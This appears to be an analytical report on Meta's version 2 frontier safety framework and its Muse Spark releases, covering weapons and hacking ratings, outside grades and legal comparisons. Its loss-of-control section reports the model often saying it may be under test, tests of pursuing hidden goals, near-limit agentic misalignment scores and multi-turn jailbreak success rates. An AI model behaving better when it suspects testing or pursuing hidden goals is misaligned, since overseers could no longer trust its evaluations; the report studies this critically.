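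Persistent attackers are a greater concern. When Meta had another AI model attack Muse Spark over several turns of conversation and adapt to its replies, 44.6% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 37.6% for GPT-5.4. These attacks covered prohibited content in general and targeted the model without the rest of Meta's product around it, so the success rate for extracting weapons advice from Meta AI may be different. The results suggest that the rating after safeguards depends heavily on the two layers Meta mostly keeps private.

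Meta designed the assessment for a model that people could use only through Meta's products. It focused on known weapons and postponed a full assessment of novel biological weapons until a future deployment called for one, though it acknowledged that the model "may show similar risks" there. It also left out malicious fine-tuning because it assumed users would not have the weights. Both choices are reasonable for a chatbot but would not be for a model that anyone can download.

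#### Cybersecurity

Muse Spark appears to have triggered the framework's rule that a model scoring above 75% in any category of simple hacking challenges must take harder tests. This assumes that Cybench counts as a set of simple challenges. Muse Spark scored 79.0% on Cybench overall, so it must have scored above 75% in at least one category. On one harder test, CyScenarioBench, it scored zero across ten scenarios. Meta rated the risk as moderate or lower.

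Meta's main reason for the rating was that the model's capabilities fell short of what the threat scenarios require. It also cited the model's refusals and Meta's own monitoring for misuse, but those are safeguards, and the rating is meant to describe the model without them. The harder tests may have justified the rating on their own, but because Meta mixed the two kinds of evidence, it is difficult to tell how close the model came to a high rating.

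#### Loss of control

In this area, Meta concluded that Muse Spark lacked the combination of abilities and tendencies that would make it dangerous. Its engineering and research skills were too limited to speed up AI development beyond Meta's capacity to test it. Its MLE-bench score supports this. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 52.0 on the same test, though Meta suspected it remembered some winning solutions. Muse Spark also struggled to pursue a hidden goal without doing noticeably worse at its main task.

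The model's tendencies were more worrying because it barely met the framework's loose limit on Agentic Misalignment. Meta described the result as "not yet relevant to Meta AI" because the assistant did not act as an agent in the way the test assumes.

Muse Spark also often said that it might be in a test. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found the highest rate of this it had seen in any model. In Meta's own tests, the model said this in 19.8% of samples on public benchmarks and 2.0% on internal ones. This is relevant to the framework's scenario of a model that behaves differently in tests than in use. A follow-up by Meta found an effect on behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or informed the launch decision. On Meta's internal tests of dangerous capabilities, the model almost never said that it might be in a test.

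The results on dangerous capabilities are probably sound. The results on tendencies are less reliable, because a model that behaves better when it suspects it is being tested could have a true rate of harmful actions above 50%. Meta also concedes that a sufficiently strategic model could make the whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests alone cannot exclude this. In chemistry and biology, Meta gave a high rating because it could not rule out a danger, but it did not do so here. It had direct evidence of dangerous knowledge in chemistry and biology, while here it had only a possibility that the model's weak performance elsewhere made unlikely.

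#### Thresholds published a day before launch

Version 2 is dated 7 April, one day before Meta launched Muse Spark. By then Meta had already run many of the tests and given early versions of the model to a small share of users, after preliminary assessments and with the chemical and biological safeguards switched on. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Meta set its illustrative figures before or after it saw the results. This hardly matters for BioTIER and MASK, where Muse Spark beat the figures easily, but it does matter for Agentic Misalignment, where the model scored 47.7% against a limit of 50%. There is no evidence that Meta fitted the limit to the model, but publishing the limit months earlier would have removed the doubt.

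Some evidence suggests that safety work affects Meta's schedule. In September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company had delayed Muse by several months for safety testing and security reviews, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He said this while arguing that AI companies can set a safe pace for themselves, and the article does not link the delay to any particular test or rating.

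### The models that followed

According to Help Net Security, at launch Meta was also rolling out a Contemplating mode, in which several agents work on a problem in parallel. The April results for Meta AI cover its Instant and Thinking versions. Running several agents at once can make a system more capable without further training, and version 2 lists new scaffolding and workflows among the changes that can require a new report. Meta promised additional reports for versions with distinct risk profiles.

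Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* describes it as "built for agentic tasks", with major gains in coding and in using tools and computers. Meta published an evaluation report for it and again released a model that it had rated high before safeguards. Because people use this model as an agent, a tendency to take harmful actions as an agent is relevant to it, and the reason Meta gave in April for discounting the Agentic Misalignment result no longer applies.

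By September Meta was claiming that Muse Spark 1.3 had caught up with the leading companies (Wheatley, 2026, *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI*). If that is true of hacking, we can infer little about the newer model from the April cybersecurity rating. In April Claude Opus 4.6 was far ahead of Muse Spark on Cybench, solving 93.0% of challenges on a single attempt, and Meta treated limited ability as the main reason for a low rating. For a model without that gap, Meta would have to justify a low rating with results from the harder tests, or rate the model high and rely on safeguards.

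Meta released Muse Glimmer's weights on 10 August and promised to release those of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Version 2 can cover a weaker model like Glimmer because it also applies to new models that match one Meta has already found to be high-risk without safeguards. The original Muse Spark has been such a model for chemistry and biology since April. Whether Glimmer needed a preparedness report therefore depends partly on how it compares with Muse Spark in those fields, even if Meta had stronger models by August.

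### A role for the board

Zuckerberg explained the return to open weights in an essay published the same day, *The Future is for Everyone*. He argued that safety depends on a balance of power and that concentrating AI in a few institutions is itself dangerous. That argument also applies to Meta's own decisions, and Zuckerberg proposed giving away some of his own authority.

eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* reports that Meta will give its independent board authority over the safety criteria for future releases. The Greek news site's account, reporter.gr's *Πέντε πράγματα που πρέπει να γνωρίζετε για το μανιφέστο του Ζάγκερμπεγκ*, goes further, with the board also deciding whether each new model meets the criteria it has approved. Zuckerberg wrote that neither he nor anyone else should be solely responsible for decisions about superintelligence, and he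 urged other companies to adopt similar structures.

If the board only approves criteria, as one account has it, the Chief AI Officer and the Director would still judge whether a model meets them, and much of version 2 depends on that judgement. If the board also rules on individual models, as in the other account, Meta would have a check that version 2 lacks. Board members would need time to consider technical advice, and some of that advice would have to come from people other than the staff whose work they are reviewing. The change would also constrain Zuckerberg less if he could replace board members who refuse to approve a model.

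### Muse Spark Open and the new framework

Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026, about nine weeks after promising to open Muse Spark 1.2. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters that can run on two high-end desktop computers. Meta says it evaluated the model in line with its "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework" and that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release".

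Meta doesn't mention version 2 in the announcement or explain how the two frameworks are related. Meta has renamed its framework before, so the new one may be version 2's successor. The new name alone doesn't show whether Meta has changed the risk levels, the required safeguards or the people who decide. Meta also doesn't say in the announcement whether the board approved the criteria or this release.

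Version 2's standards make an open release harder to justify than the April launch. Of the three safeguards Meta relied on for Muse Spark, only the model's refusals remain once people run it on their own computers. Meta says it gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training, but it also invites developers to train the model further. If Muse Spark Open is high-risk without its refusals, as Muse Spark was, they would have to remain effective after that further training. Meta would also have to complete the assessment of novel biological weapons that it postponed in April.

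Meta published detailed results in a model card and said a full evaluation report would be "available soon". Under version 2, a report that follows soon after a release might still count as timely. If readers then find a flaw in Meta's reasoning, the company can withdraw or restrict a hosted model, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

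## How outside trackers and critics judged it

There appear to be few outside assessments of version 2. The clearest is the July 2026 *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven AI researchers and governance experts graded nine companies and gave Meta a C- for its safety framework and a D+ overall.

Some other well-known comparisons predate version 2. METR's dates from December 2025. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks companies' safety practices, was last updated in September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. SaferAI, a non-profit specialising in risk management, updated its own ratings of company frameworks in July 2026. It also gave the institute its indicators and evidence, but the institute's panel assigned the C-.

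### The grade and the reasons for it

The panel considered how each company identifies risks, sets thresholds for them, reduces them and governs the process. Reviewers chose their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades. The evidence covered the period up to 3 June 2026 and included Meta's answers to a questionnaire.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* gave Meta's framework a D+ when version 1 was still in force. Version 2 therefore coincided with a one-step rise in the grade. Anthropic's framework received a B-, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C and xAI's a D.

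Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Meta also rose from sixth to fourth place overall. The change in rank exaggerates its progress. Meta's score rose from 1.10 to 1.32 on a scale where a C is 2.0, and it would have placed fourth in July even with its old score, because the two companies just above it in December had both fallen below 0.9.

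Reviewers praised Meta's "strong threat modeling". They objected that the framework narrows which risks count, doesn't disclose thresholds and gives the board no power over deployment. They also considered its treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate.

That last criticism is only partly fair. The evidence sheet given to reviewers lists no performance thresholds or benchmarks for chemical and biological risks. Meta omits the score at which a model becomes high-risk, but it names BioTIER and gives example refusal rates for it. Reviewers who relied on the sheet may have overestimated the gap.

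The index's harshest phrase about loss of control, "entirely inadequate," is also weaker evidence than it seems. The Future of Life Institute's key findings apply it to several companies' efforts, including Meta's loss-of-control provisions, but in the detailed findings it comes from one reviewer who was discussing Anthropic. Meta did receive an F for existential safety, but that grade covers its research and overall strategy as well as its written rules.

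The evidence sheets also date version 1.1 to 14 July 2025, but the copy in the AGORA archive has the February date. If the July date is right, Meta revised its framework once without recording the revision in version 2's change log.

### Early objections to version 1

In February 2025, critics of version 1 complained that its cybersecurity thresholds were very high and that it described safeguards in little detail. Version 2 largely addresses the first complaint, since a model no longer has to automate a whole attack on a well-defended network to reach a threshold, though the standard for finding unknown software flaws is still demanding.

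Version 2 describes safeguards in more detail than version 1, which gave short examples such as fine-tuning, filtering for misuse and staged release. For a model with dangerous hacking skills, Meta now promises to study whether attackers or defenders would gain more from it, consider giving defenders preferential access, and retest the model with available protections. These could include rate limits, identity checks and classifiers (programs that flag dangerous requests or answers). Meta also commits to testing whether the model refuses high-risk hacking requests but, unlike for biology, gives no refusal rate.

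Another early objection was that Meta could avoid stopping development by proposing a narrower deployment or pointing to safeguards so strict that they made the model much less useful. Under Version 2, Meta can still avoid stopping by proposing a narrower deployment if the model would uniquely enable an attack. That doesn't work if the model is dangerous during development, because that test doesn't depend on how Meta plans to release the model.

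### Whether Meta would still stop

The Future of Life Institute says Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said in a comment published by the institute that companies were planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

Meta's policy doesn't allow that, since it requires validated safeguards before Meta deploys a high-risk or critical model. Reviewers also complained that all the developers excuse themselves from strict rules when competitors don't follow similar ones. OpenAI can adjust its safeguards in light of the risk from other companies' models, and Anthropic can take competitors into account when it justifies going ahead. Version 2 has no such clause, so on this point it is stricter than the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, which both received better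 grades than Meta.

The complaint about pausing is still justified. In the introduction to version 1, Meta wrote that if it could not mitigate a critical risk, it would "stop development and implement the measures outlined in Table 1". Version 2 has almost the same sentence but omits "stop development". Meta now says it would respond to a risk it can't mitigate by following a table that consists mainly of mitigations, and a ban is only implied.

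### Who checks the decision-makers

The panel recommended that Meta set up a way to audit its framework. Other companies have some of the checks that Meta lacks. A committee of OpenAI's board can reverse a deployment decision, and Anthropic plans to hire an outside reviewer about once a year to check whether it followed its procedures. Google DeepMind's framework, like Meta's, describes no audit.

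Meta's best defense is that version 2 names the two officials responsible, whereas version 1 left release decisions to an unnamed "leadership team". The internal governance team's periodic reviews are also close to an internal audit, although the Future of Life Institute records no such audit.

But the same two officials also confirm changes to the framework, so they help write the rules that they apply.

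### Thresholds given as examples

The panel criticized Meta, like most companies, for not making its thresholds measurable. In a footnote to version 1, Meta argued that the science of evaluation was not robust enough for definitive measures of how much a model helps an attacker. In version 2, Meta says it has no fixed set of tests because suitable tests change as models improve.

This is a good reason to revise the numbers often, but a weaker one for leaving them non-binding, since Meta could commit to figures for each model before testing it and publish them with the results. Currently, if a model missed an example figure, Meta could still release it without clearly breaking its rules.

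Numerical thresholds alone would not solve the problem. xAI has published them for biological and chemical misuse and for loss of control, yet its framework received a lower grade than Meta's. Reviewers considered xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because the company had not specified who makes or oversees the decisions.

### Open weights

The institute's summary of the panel's comments on Meta's framework doesn't mention open weights, but the framework has a gap in how it covers them. Before publishing a model's weights, Meta must consider attackers who train the model further. The framework gives no refusal rate that the model should maintain after such training, even though refusals are the main safeguard left once the weights are public.

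Meta defends openness by arguing that outside researchers can inspect an open model and assess its capabilities independently. The researchers could find dangers that Meta missed, but by then Meta could no longer withdraw the weights.

Meta also says it weighs a model's benefits when deciding how to release it, but concedes that they are hard to quantify. The rules don't allow benefits to offset a risk above moderate. Benefits could still influence how Meta judges a borderline risk, and version 2 doesn't require it to report its judgements of risks and benefits separately.

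### Comparison with California law and the EU code

Some outside requirements are more specific than version 2. Meta is legally required to follow California's SB 53. Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The table shows where the differences matter most.

| Subject | Outside requirement | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
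| Models covered | California: more than 10^26 operations in training | At least 10^26 operations, or high capability in a covered risk area |
| Scale of harm | California: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | "Large-scale casualties" or "significant financial loss" in cybersecurity, without figures |
| Thresholds | California: describe them. EU: make them clear and measurable for each risk | Three risk levels, with example figures for some tests |
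| Internal use | California: describe how the company reviews risks and safeguards before using a model extensively itself | Regular assessments, with summaries to authorities "as appropriate" |
| Whistleblowers | California: anonymous internal channel with monthly updates | Anonymous channel planned, with "regular updates" |
| Risk areas | EU: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation | No manipulation; nuclear and radiological risks unrated |
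| Security | EU: specify which attackers the defences should stop | "Internal and external threat actors" |

Meta seems to have written version 2 with the California law in mind. The law covers risks that a model would "materially contribute" to, and Meta defines "substantially contribute" as being "a material factor". The law also covers harm that arises during development, as Meta's critical level now does. Meta's promise about whistleblowers repeats the law's phrase "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" almost word for word. Complying with the law is therefore another plausible reason Meta dropped "uniquely enable".

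Version 2 doesn't define the scale of "large-scale casualties", so it is less clear than the law about how much harm counts. If Meta means thousands of deaths, its framework would omit some incidents that the law covers. Anthropic avoids this problem by having a compliance framework with figures similar to the law's and a separate policy for more extreme risks, while Meta uses one document for both.

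California law requires a company to describe its thresholds in detail but not to express them as numbers, so the panel's complaint about thresholds doesn't show that Meta is breaking the law. The law also requires Meta to follow its own framework, but phrases such as "as appropriate" and "commercially practicable" would make it harder to prove that Meta hadn't.

The law also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally. The "relevant authorities" that Meta mentions but doesn't name could include that office. Version 2 contains no schedule for sending the summaries.

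Meta was still developing its whistleblower protocol in April 2026, although the law had taken effect in January. Meta's existing complaints policy may already have met the legal requirements. The Future of Life Institute considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but found that the company's conduct undermined it. Reviewers cited Meta's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts criticism of the company, and other cases in which it suppressed dissent. Employees deciding whether to report a concern may give more weight to that record than to a new protocol.

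#### A code Meta refused to sign

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the EU code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Refusing to sign doesn't exempt Meta from the Act, so Meta must show compliance another way.

Version 2 resembles the EU's code of practice in places. Meta promises the Director of Alignment and Risk enough "human, financial, and computational resources", the same list that appears in the code. It also promises reports that cover much of what the code's signatories must document for the EU's AI Office, including test results, safeguards and reasons for going ahead.

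The largest gap is harmful manipulation, which signatories must always treat as a serious risk. The omission matters more for Meta than for most developers because an AI assistant inside widely used social networks has unusual opportunities to influence people. Meta could argue that manipulation usually builds up slowly and so doesn't meet its criteria for catastrophic outcomes.

Meta also doesn't specify whether its security protections should stop a criminal group or a well-funded state, so readers can't judge whether "heightened access controls" would be enough. Google DeepMind, by contrast, links dangerous capabilities to security levels from the research organisation RAND.

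The code also calls for someone to assure the board that the company's risk management is adequate, with support from internal auditors and, where appropriate, external ones. Illinois's SB 315, which the institute lists among state laws that are in force or due to take effect, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Meta may therefore need an outside audit of its compliance with that law, even though its framework doesn't provide for one.
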